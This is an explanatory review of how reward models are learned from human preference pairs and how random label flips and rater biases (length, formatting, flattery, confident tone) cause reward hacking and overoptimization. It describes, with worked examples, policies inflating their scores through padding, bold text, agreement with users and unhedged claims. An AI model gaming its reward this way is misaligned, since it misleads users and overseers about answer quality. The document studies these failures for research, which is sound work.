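# Noisy and Biased Annotations as a Cause of Reward Hacking, and the Reward-Learning Objectives Designed to Resist Them

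## How a reward model is learned from raters' choices

Chat models such as ChatGPT first learn to predict the next word of ordinary text, then learn to imitate demonstration answers written by people. Neither stage gives developers much control over whether the model chooses the more useful, more honest or safer of two fluent answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for gaining that control. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

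Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this method work with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. Their contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method has since been applied to language models, where it is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also describes a newer kind of training for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. RLHF is still used for qualities that no program can check, and the reward for those depends entirely on the human comparisons.

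### From choices to scores

A rater (a person, or increasingly another language model) reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. The record of that choice is a preference pair. A statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. A user asked whether the model knew who South Africa's president was. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources because political positions change. The rater chose the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more polite, and the label doesn't record which of these qualities led to the choice.

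Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But a comparison is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, developers assume something about how raters choose, and the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Each answer has a hidden strength, and the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is the exponential of a reward r, this becomes

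P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

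The predicted choice between two answers to a prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to that prompt doesn't change the predictions, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes it harder to combine several reward models, because each may have a different zero point for each prompt.

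The reward model itself is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts it so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible under the formula above. That is the same as minimising the logistic loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all the pairs. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. When the margin is 2, so that the reward model clearly agrees with the rater, the loss is 0.13. At a margin of 0 it is 0.69, and at −2 it is 2.13.

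The slope of this loss determines how strongly each pair affects the scores during training. Its magnitude is σ(−margin), the probability that the reward model currently gives to the choice the rater did *not* make. A pair with a margin of 2 gets a weight of 0.12, and a pair with a margin of −2 gets a weight of 0.88. This weighting is sensible if the labels are right, because it focuses training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. But if the model has ranked a pair correctly and the label is wrong, the wrong label gets the heavy weight.

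### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model that developers now train against the score. The obvious aim would be to maximise the average score of its answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show why this goes badly: the best possible policy under that aim gives the single top-scoring answer every time and nothing else. This would happen even if the score were perfect. So developers charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, and maximise

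average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the policy at the start. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the answers that the policy now gives. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and it grows large when the new policy often gives answers that the old one would almost never have given. Lambert reports that this KL penalty was still the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026.

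The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's answers, so they can be combined into one. Apart from a constant, that average equals −β times the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the right-hand side. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

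β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for departing from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often, and one scores 1 point higher than the other. With β = 10, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 1.1 times as often as the other. With β = 1 it gives that answer 2.7 times as often, and with β = 0.1 about 22,000 times as often. Even if the starting policy gave the higher-scoring answer only once in a thousand tries, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 would give it 22 times as often as the other. A small β therefore turns slight differences in score into large differences in how often the policy gives each answer, even when the score differences come from a mistake in the reward model.

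Rafailov and colleagues argue that the penalty is useful in practice because it keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate. This helps, but only to a limited extent. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move when the improvement is genuine. The penalty discourages all movement, whether or not it brings genuine improvement.

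Developers can't compute Z(x) in practice because it sums over every possible answer, so they approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update shifts probability slightly towards the answers that scored well.

There is also a way to use a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n, the policy draws n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute how far this moves the output from the starting policy with the formula

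KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which Eisenstein and colleagues treat as an upper bound. It gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so the distance grows slowly even as the cost of drawing answers climbs. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. A KL of 6 reached by one method is thus not comparable with a KL of 6 reached by the other.

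### The same loss applied directly to the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution above and turns it round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

The troublesome Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both answers of a pair, and since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, it cancels. What remains goes straight into the logistic loss:

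loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] ).

This is the earlier loss with a new margin, which measures how much more the policy has raised the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, relative to where it started. Training needs only the preference pairs and the two sets of probabilities. Because DPO doesn't use a scoring model or sample new answers, it takes much less compute to run. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct among the well-known models that used DPO or a variant.

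Like reward-model training, DPO assumes Bradley-Terry raters and gives the most weight to pairs on which the model and the label disagree. But a wrong label now affects the policy directly, with no intermediate reward model to inspect or repair. Lambert notes that DPO and related methods are also prone to overoptimization.

### True reward, gold reward and reward hacking

The reward model's score stands in for the true reward, which is how good an answer is by the developers' own standard and can't be observed directly. Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its score through errors in the score, without raising the true reward. Liu and colleagues describe the typical symptoms as repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that the reward model rates highly and people rate poorly. They also stress that a reward model can predict held-out choices well and still fail in this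 way, because training shifts the policy towards answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

Overoptimization is the stage at which the score is still rising while the true reward falls. Many authors use the term interchangeably with reward hacking, but the distinction is useful because a policy may exploit some errors in the score while its answers are still improving overall.

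Researchers can't observe the true reward directly, so they need a substitute to measure when it falls. Most later work has borrowed the one introduced by Gao and colleagues, who treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. As they optimized harder against a small model, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design at a more current scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

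Gao and colleagues' labels contained no mistakes, because they always marked the answer with the higher gold score as better. The gold score still fell. Bad labels are therefore not necessary for overoptimization. A limited reward model and limited data are enough, and the remaining question is how much worse bad labels make it. The design is also limited because the gold reward model is itself a trained model. If it also overrates long answers, padding will raise the gold score and look like a real improvement.

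### Random flips and rater bias

Labels go wrong in two different ways. One is a random flip, in which a label is reversed by chance, with a probability (the flip rate) that does not depend on what the two answers contain. For example, a tired rater might prefer the left-hand answer but click on the right-hand one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models such errors as arbitrary labels from fatigue, misunderstanding or lack of attention.

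The Bradley-Terry model already allows for rater error that depends on how close the two answers are in quality. Under the model, raters pick the worse of two nearly equal answers almost half the time and make almost no mistakes when one answer is far better. Aouad and colleagues use "noisy preferences" to mean this kind of noise. A slip of the mouse, however, is as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. A random answer is wrong half the time, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5% and limits the predicted probability for any pair to at most 95%.

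Rater bias is a systematic preference for a feature other than quality. A common example is a rater who skims and picks the longer answer because it looks more thorough. Lambert lists wordiness, formatting and flattery of the user's stated beliefs among the common biases. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the general case as "an annotator bias tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference".

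Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that errors which are independent and centred on a stable preference tend to fade as the dataset grows, whereas errors that lean in the same direction persist. For example, suppose that careful raters would choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, and that 10% of labels flip at random. A will then win 74% of the time in the data. Its lead is smaller, but more labels still make it clearer that A is ahead.

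If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model will learn to score the longer answer 0.4 higher. More labels will only make the estimate of that 60% more precise. By the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, a difference of 0.4 is enough to move a policy from giving both answers equally often to giving the longer one 98% of the time.

What to do about such errors depends on how common they are and how they turn into something a policy can exploit. Researchers take four approaches. Some correct the loss to allow for mislabelled pairs, while others try to identify individual unreliable labels. A third group removes known biases, such as length and style, from the reward. A fourth trains several reward models and distrusts the score where the models disagree. Across these groups, researchers dispute how much harm random noise does by itself, whether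 a rater who disagrees with the others has made an error, and whether removing one bias only moves the exploitation somewhere else.

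## How noisy and how biased those choices are

Researchers measure random flips and rater bias in different ways. Random flips show up when two raters, or one rater on two occasions, judge the same thing differently. Comparing raters doesn't reveal a bias they share, because raters who all prefer long answers will agree with one another. To find a bias, researchers usually change one feature of an answer and see whether the verdict changes.

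### Disagreement between raters

In the early RLHF studies of language models, from about 2020 to 2022, two people who compared the same pair of answers agreed roughly 60 to 75% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%. To turn agreement into a flip rate, suppose that every pair has one correct label and that each rater independently reverses it with probability e. The two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

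agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

An agreement of 75% then means each rater errs about 15% of the time, and an agreement of 60% means about 28%. Some of this error comes not from carelessness but from pairs that are nearly equal in quality, where the Bradley-Terry model expects disagreement. Some comes from raters who want different things from an answer, though whether that counts as error is disputed. The calculation misses any mistake that both raters make for the same reason.

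*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise without a second rater. It used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. The noise ratio, or share of samples flagged, was 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of human choices (125,334 of 321,600 samples), and 48% for SHP, which derives its labels from votes on Reddit. It was far lower for UltraFeedback (6.1%), HelpSteer (3.6%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (1.4%).

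The 39% is probably not a flip rate. If raters reversed 39% of labels independently, two of them would agree only 52% of the time, well below what the early studies found. Pan and colleagues give few details about HH-RLHF, but their method works on single answers rather than pairs, and 321,600 is exactly twice the number of pairs in that dataset's training set. This suggests they split each pair and labelled one answer good and the other bad. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one would then be labelled bad and look mislabelled.

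A low ratio doesn't prove the labels are good either. A classifier can learn a bias as easily as it learns quality, so if raters always favour long answers, that bias won't cause Cleanlab to flag their labels.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Different tastes may explain why two raters disagree, but not why one person scores the same thing differently on two occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in the datasets PRISM, whose participants score answers on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms, whose raters score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100.

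The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector, then picked pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity cut-off was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated an identical prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's own scores.

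The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of the similar pairs they had rated, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%. Across all PRISM raters, however, only 136 of the 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. The two PRISM figures can both be right if a minority of consistent raters supplied most of the pairs. With only 683 pairs among PRISM's 1,500 participants, many of the individual rates probably rest on very few pairs, and the 19.9% is a better guide to how much of the data is inconsistent.

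In 44 of the 136 cases the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical, so the content can't explain the difference in scores. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, the rater had no real opinion to report. In 14 they thought the rater had made up a judgement on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, one rater gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive.

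The PluriHarms figure mixes rater noise with real differences in harm, because only three of its seven prompt pairs had the same meaning. In each of the other four, one request was more harmful and raters should have scored it higher. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

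These errors are also biased in one direction. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since a rater who gives nearly everything 95 can't be 15 points inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

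These findings are about scores, but a preference pair records only which answer the rater chose. A rater whose score for an answer drifts by 20 points will still choose it if the alternative is much worse, so the inconsistency rates probably overstate how often a choice would reverse.

### How bias benchmarks work

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark covering twelve biases, from pairs of answers that people had already labelled. For most of these biases, a language model rewrites the pair so that the worse answer gains a feature, such as extra length or a confident tone, and the better answer loses it. The rest of the content is supposed to stay the same, and a stronger model discards rewrites that seem to have changed which answer is better. The benchmark measures what share of a model's correct verdicts become wrong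 after the rewrite.

Zhou and colleagues tested seven reward models and eleven model judges (language models acting as raters). The table gives the lowest and highest shares of correct verdicts that turned wrong.

| Feature moved to the worse answer | Seven reward models | Eleven model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12.5–38.2% | 11.2–73.8% |
| Attractive formatting | 20.4–50.2% | 12.2–61.9% |
| Confident tone | 6.3–28.1% | 5.9–68.4% |
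| Agreement or flattery | 10.5–20.5% | 8.1–50.3% |

Not all of these reversals are due to bias. Across all the edits, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest open reward models, changed 288 verdicts from correct to wrong and 243 from wrong to correct, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, from 83%. Its verdicts on close pairs seem more unstable than biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, changed 1,087 verdicts from correct to wrong and only 118 from wrong to correct, which shows a clear bias.

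Good accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't guarantee low bias. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI matched the Skywork model's 83% accuracy, but the edits turned twice as many of its correct judgments into wrong ones.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) made length the best-known of these biases. The researchers found that, in three settings, longer answers accounted for most of the reward gained through RLHF. A reward based solely on length reproduced most of the improvement over models that had only imitated demonstrations. They traced the problem mainly to reward models, which easily picked up a length bias from the preference data.

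Developers have since curated their data to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five reward models: an old one based on the DeBERTa language model and four recent ones at or near the top of the leaderboards. It used three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average), and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model unaffected by length should rank the two correct versions above the wrong answer equally often.

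The DeBERTa model's accuracy was 49.5%, about chance, when the correct answers were short, and 83.7% when they were padded. But padding the correct answers lowered the four recent models' accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points, so they more often chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

The Allen Institute model had the largest fall, from 81% to 56%. But in JudgeBiasBench it had the strongest bias towards longer answers of all seven reward models, with 38% of its correct verdicts becoming wrong. The model appears to favour length on the benchmark's more varied prompts and to penalize it in maths.

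### Lists, bold text and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formatting in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones, and lists appeared in 39% of winning answers and 32% of losing ones. Emoji use hardly differed. But we can't tell from these counts whether people like formatting or whether better models happen to use more of it.

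The researchers also removed one type of formatting at a time from answers and used preference models to compare the versions with and without it, using 200 pairs for each type. Three reward models of the Llama 3 generation scored the version with bold text higher in 78 to 98% of pairs, and the version with a list higher in 51 to 84%. Emojis raised the score in 55% of pairs for one model, but in only 15% and 28% for the other two.

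Win rates like these measure how consistently a format raises the score, but not by how much. If raters only slightly prefer bold text, a reward model will learn a small bonus for it, and even a small bonus makes the bold version score higher in every pair of otherwise equal answers.

The size of the bonus matters when it competes with something else, such as correctness. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favored the wrong answer. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran five reward models on the hard portion of that benchmark, where their accuracy averaged 52.5% and ranged from 45 to 60%. It also tested them on Arena votes in which people had chosen against the more attractive style, and the models agreed with the voters only 20 to 51% of the time. That test set is deliberately difficult and some of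 the five models are no longer recent, so the figures don't describe typical performance, but they do show that style can outweigh what people preferred.

It takes very little data to create a bias of this kind. Zhang and colleagues started from up to 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and removed every pair that contained bold text or lists. A reward model trained on the rest chose bold versions 57.5% of the time and list versions 51% of the time. They then mixed in a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it:

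| Share of added pairs | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

An addition of 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. The experiment is close to a worst case, because the answers in the added pairs differed only in formatting and the cleaned data contained no pairs in which a plain answer beat a formatted one. Ordinary data contains some of those pairs, which would reduce the reward model's bonus for formatting. But a developer who filters out a format altogether removes them too, and a few hundred biased pairs that slip through can then determine how the reward model treats that format.

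### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers to test whether reward models favor agreement with the user. For each model, they kept only the questions it got right when it scored the options by themselves, then added the user's own suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it in 24 to 63% of cases. The DeBERTa model was the worst at 63%, and the recent Allen Institute model reached 58%. Ignorance can't explain these errors, since each model had ranked the options correctly without the suggestion.

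JudgeBiasBench reports lower figures for reward models, 10.5 to 20.5%, but the two tests measure somewhat different things. JudgeBiasBench rewrites the worse answer to agree with or flatter the user. Fein and colleagues put a wrong belief into the user's message and test whether the reward model favors answers that agree with it.

### Confident tone

To test for confidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. They argue that a good reward model should rank plain correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong ones. The reward models didn't follow this order. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average, and by 31 points for the worst of the five models.

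When both answers were wrong, the models generally favoured the one without the hedge. On multiple-choice maths problems, the four recent reward models gave the hedged wrong answer the higher score less than 6% of the time. Training against such a score rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right. But the effect varies with the subject. On one set of factual questions, the Allen Institute model gave the hedged wrong answer the higher score 63% of the time.

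### The style of a familiar model

Reward models may also respond to how closely an answer resembles a particular language model's writing. To measure this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to real user prompts and computed each answer's probability under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Roughly speaking, an answer is in one model's style if it is much more probable under that model than under the others. They then checked whether the reward rose or fell with this resemblance.

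The rank correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value for all five reward models, so a language model's style accounts for about 1% of the variation in how answers rank. For some individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4 to 16% of the variation. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on hedging because nobody edited the answers. If one language model writes better answers than the others, rewards should rise with resemblance to it.

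### Which biases come from the raters

A reward model can inherit a bias from its raters or develop one that they don't have. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, distinguished the two by showing the same edited pairs of responses to people and to models. They tested length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. The four reward models in the study had all learned from the same public preference dataset, so the researchers could also examine its raters' choices.

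The preference for lists largely reflected the raters' own taste. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. On the edited pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases, the lowest rate for any feature.

By contrast, raters had chosen the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time in the training sample. On the edited pairs, where jargon was supposed to be the only difference, the reward models went against the human majority more than half the time, and they did the same with vague answers. The reward models favoured both features, though people were at best indifferent to them. This is plausibly because jargon in ordinary answers tends to come with something raters value, such as expertise, and the reward model partly rewards the jargon itself. Across the five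 features, the correlation with people's choices on the edited pairs was slightly negative (−0.12), and the correlation with the reward model's choices was clearly positive (+0.36).

A bias can also enter before anyone rates anything, through the choice of which models write the answers. Some developers save the cost of raters by having a large model and a small model answer every prompt, and always labelling the large model's answer as the better one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show what goes wrong. Let p be the share of the large model's answers that have some stylistic feature, and q the share for the small model. If the two models write their answers independently, someone who sees only this feature can guess the label correctly with probability

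½ + ½ · |p − q|.

If the large model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone predict 70% of the labels. More data doesn't help, because every new pair comes from the same two models. When the answers come from many models, such style differences partly cancel, but differences in length won't if stronger models generally write longer answers.

Curci and colleagues then trained a small language model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, with DPO. A dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a model judge, raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points. Datasets built from a single pair of models left the score almost unchanged on average (−0.1 points). The two kinds of dataset differ in both the mix of answers and the source of the labels. But adding more models without a judge closed part of the gap, so the lack of variety explains at least some of it.

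### Human raters and model judges

Model judges are cheaper and faster than people, but their biases are often stronger. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the answers Arena users preferred were 20% longer than the ones they rejected. The gap was 36% for GPT-4, which judged a different set of answers. Bold text appeared in 43% of the answers GPT-4 preferred and 17% of those it rejected.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because people and model judges saw the same pairs. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. The reward models chose it at roughly the human rate, so they were closer to people than the model judges were. Model judges also seem to be harsher on doubt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which model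 judges penalized expressions of uncertainty and people did not.

The judge's instructions may affect how much formatting biases its choices. GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback, but it scored each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Bold text appeared in 3.2% of the preferred answers and 2.6% of the others, a much smaller gap than in the data where GPT-4 gave a single overall verdict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the specific criteria reduced the influence of formatting.

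The choice of judge matters at least as much. Across all twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench, 10% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The four models fine-tuned for judging did worse than most of the general-purpose models, at 24 to 42%. When Zhou and colleagues moved the better answer from first place to second, GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 53% of its correct verdicts and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reversed 8%.

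## How errors in labels become errors a policy can exploit

A wrong label does harm only if it changes a policy's answers, which depends on the margins the reward model learns and how strongly developers optimize the policy against them. We can calculate this effect exactly for a prompt with only two possible answers.

### A prompt with two answers

Suppose the concise answer has a true reward of 1 and the padded answer, which makes the same point in three times as many words, has a true reward of 0. The starting policy gives the padded answer 10% of the time, so its average true reward is 0.9. Careful raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model choose the concise answer 73% of the time. With enough of their labels, a reward model learns the correct margin of 1, and the optimal policy at β = 0.25 gives the padded answer only 0.2% of the time.

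Now suppose that 20% of the labels flip at random. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a paper on learning from raters of differing reliability, gives the probability of a choice in this case as

P(A chosen over B) = q · σ(m) + (1 − q) · σ(−m),

where m is the true margin and q is the probability that the rater reports the label correctly. With q = 0.8, the concise answer wins 64% of the time instead of 73%, and the reward model learns a margin of log(0.639/0.361) = 0.57. The margin is much smaller, but the concise answer is still ahead. The padded share at β = 0.25 rises only to about 1%.

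A length bias, by contrast, can reverse which answer raters prefer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, model a rater as adding a personal bias to each answer's reward and picking the answer with the higher total. If these biases vary from rater to rater in the right way, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. But suppose all raters also share a bias that adds 1.5 points for extra length. The padded answer, with a reward of 0, then scores 1.5 against the concise answer's 1, so the concise answer's margin is −0.5.

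| Labels | Learned margin | Padded share at β = 0.25 | Padded share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 1 | 0.2% | 0.0005% |
| 20% random flips | 0.57 | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| Length bias of 1.5 | −0.5 | 45% | 94% |
| Length bias and 20% flips | −0.30 | 27% | 68% |

With the length bias, lowering β raises the average score from 1.05 at the start to 1.23 and then 1.47, while the average true reward falls from 0.9 to 0.55 and then 0.06. With random flips alone, lowering β improves the policy.

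In the last row, adding random flips to biased labels makes the policy pad less, because flips shrink every margin, including one that a bias has created. For two answers, flips have the same effect as a higher β, so a developer who lowered β from 0.25 to 0.14 would get back the policy that careful raters would have produced. A loss corrected for the flip rate would restore the margin of 1. With more answers, the match is only approximate, because flips shrink large margins more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, a true margin of 4 shrinks to 1.32, and no margin can exceed 1.39.

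### When the order of answers survives

If the better answer of a pair would win with probability P, and raters reverse the label with probability e, it wins with probability

½ + (1 − 2e)(P − ½).

As long as e is below ½, this probability stays on the same side of ½ as P. With unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, the better answer therefore still gets the higher reward. When e is ½, the labels carry no information, and when it is above ½, the reward model learns the reverse order.

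Uniform random flips are unlikely to reverse the majority label, since that takes a flip rate above 50%, but a bias can reverse it on particular pairs. The length bias in the example changes the labels as much as a 77% flip rate on that pair would. If one pair in ten looked like this and the rest had no errors, the average flip rate would be under 8%. A reward model can therefore rank some kinds of answers incorrectly even when the average flip rate is low.

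The one-half condition is exact for two answers, or for any number of answers if every pair has the same flip rate. It can fail when the rates differ. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem showing that Bradley-Terry training, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative.

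In a hypothetical example, careful raters choose answer A over B 60% of the time, A over C 90% of the time and B over C 86% of the time, which fits the Bradley-Terry model. If A is a terse technical answer and C is a fluent wrong one, and raters reverse 40% of the labels on the A–C pair alone, A beats C only 58% of the time. Averaged over its two opponents, A then wins 59% of its comparisons and B wins 63%, so the reward model ranks B first, even though raters still prefer A when comparing it directly with B and no pair has a flip rate above 40%.

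Many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, answers are then ranked by how many head-to-head majorities they win. This would put A back in first place, since A still wins both of its contests. But it makes the length bias worse. Biased raters choose the padded answer 62% of the time, so the majority of a large enough panel will choose it almost every time.

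Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. This is true for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. A policy trained with a KL penalty also responds to the size of the margins, which is why the padded share rose from 0.2% to 1.1% in the example even though the ranking was correct.

### Finite data and the luck of the winner

Real datasets are limited. Sun and colleagues contrast Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models each took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, with reward modelling, where raters typically compare each answer only once. The reward model therefore has to estimate an answer's score from its resemblance to other answers, and the only direct evidence about a pair may be a single flipped label.

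Flips also make each label less informative. The number of labels needed to tell a small preference from a coin toss grows with the inverse square of that preference, and a flip rate of e multiplies the preference by 1 − 2e. Close pairs therefore need about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. With a fixed budget, flips lead to larger random errors in the scores.

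These errors go in both directions and may average out to zero over all answers, but not over the answers that a policy selects. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both contribute.

Suppose that true quality and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A perfect score would let best-of-100 gain 2.51 in true reward on average. The noisy score is the sum of quality and error, so it has a standard deviation of 1.41 and its highest value among 100 answers averages 3.55. Gao and colleagues give the formula for how much of such a score is real:

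expected true reward = score · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

Here the fraction is one half. The winner's true reward is about 1.77 on average, and the other 1.77 points of its score come from error. If better data reduced the standard deviation of the error to 0.5, the winner's average true reward would be 2.24.

But noise of this kind never makes further selection harmful. Best-of-10,000 on the same noisy score gains 2.72, which is still better than 1.77. Gao and colleagues likewise note that, under their formula, the gold reward would keep rising with the score if such noise were the only problem, but in their experiments the gold reward fell.

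Aouad and colleagues use a similar picture, in which a policy picks among normally distributed answers on the evidence of comparisons, to work out how much gain the data can support. They prove that no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this ceiling, and it risks overoptimization. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, raises it by roughly 40%.

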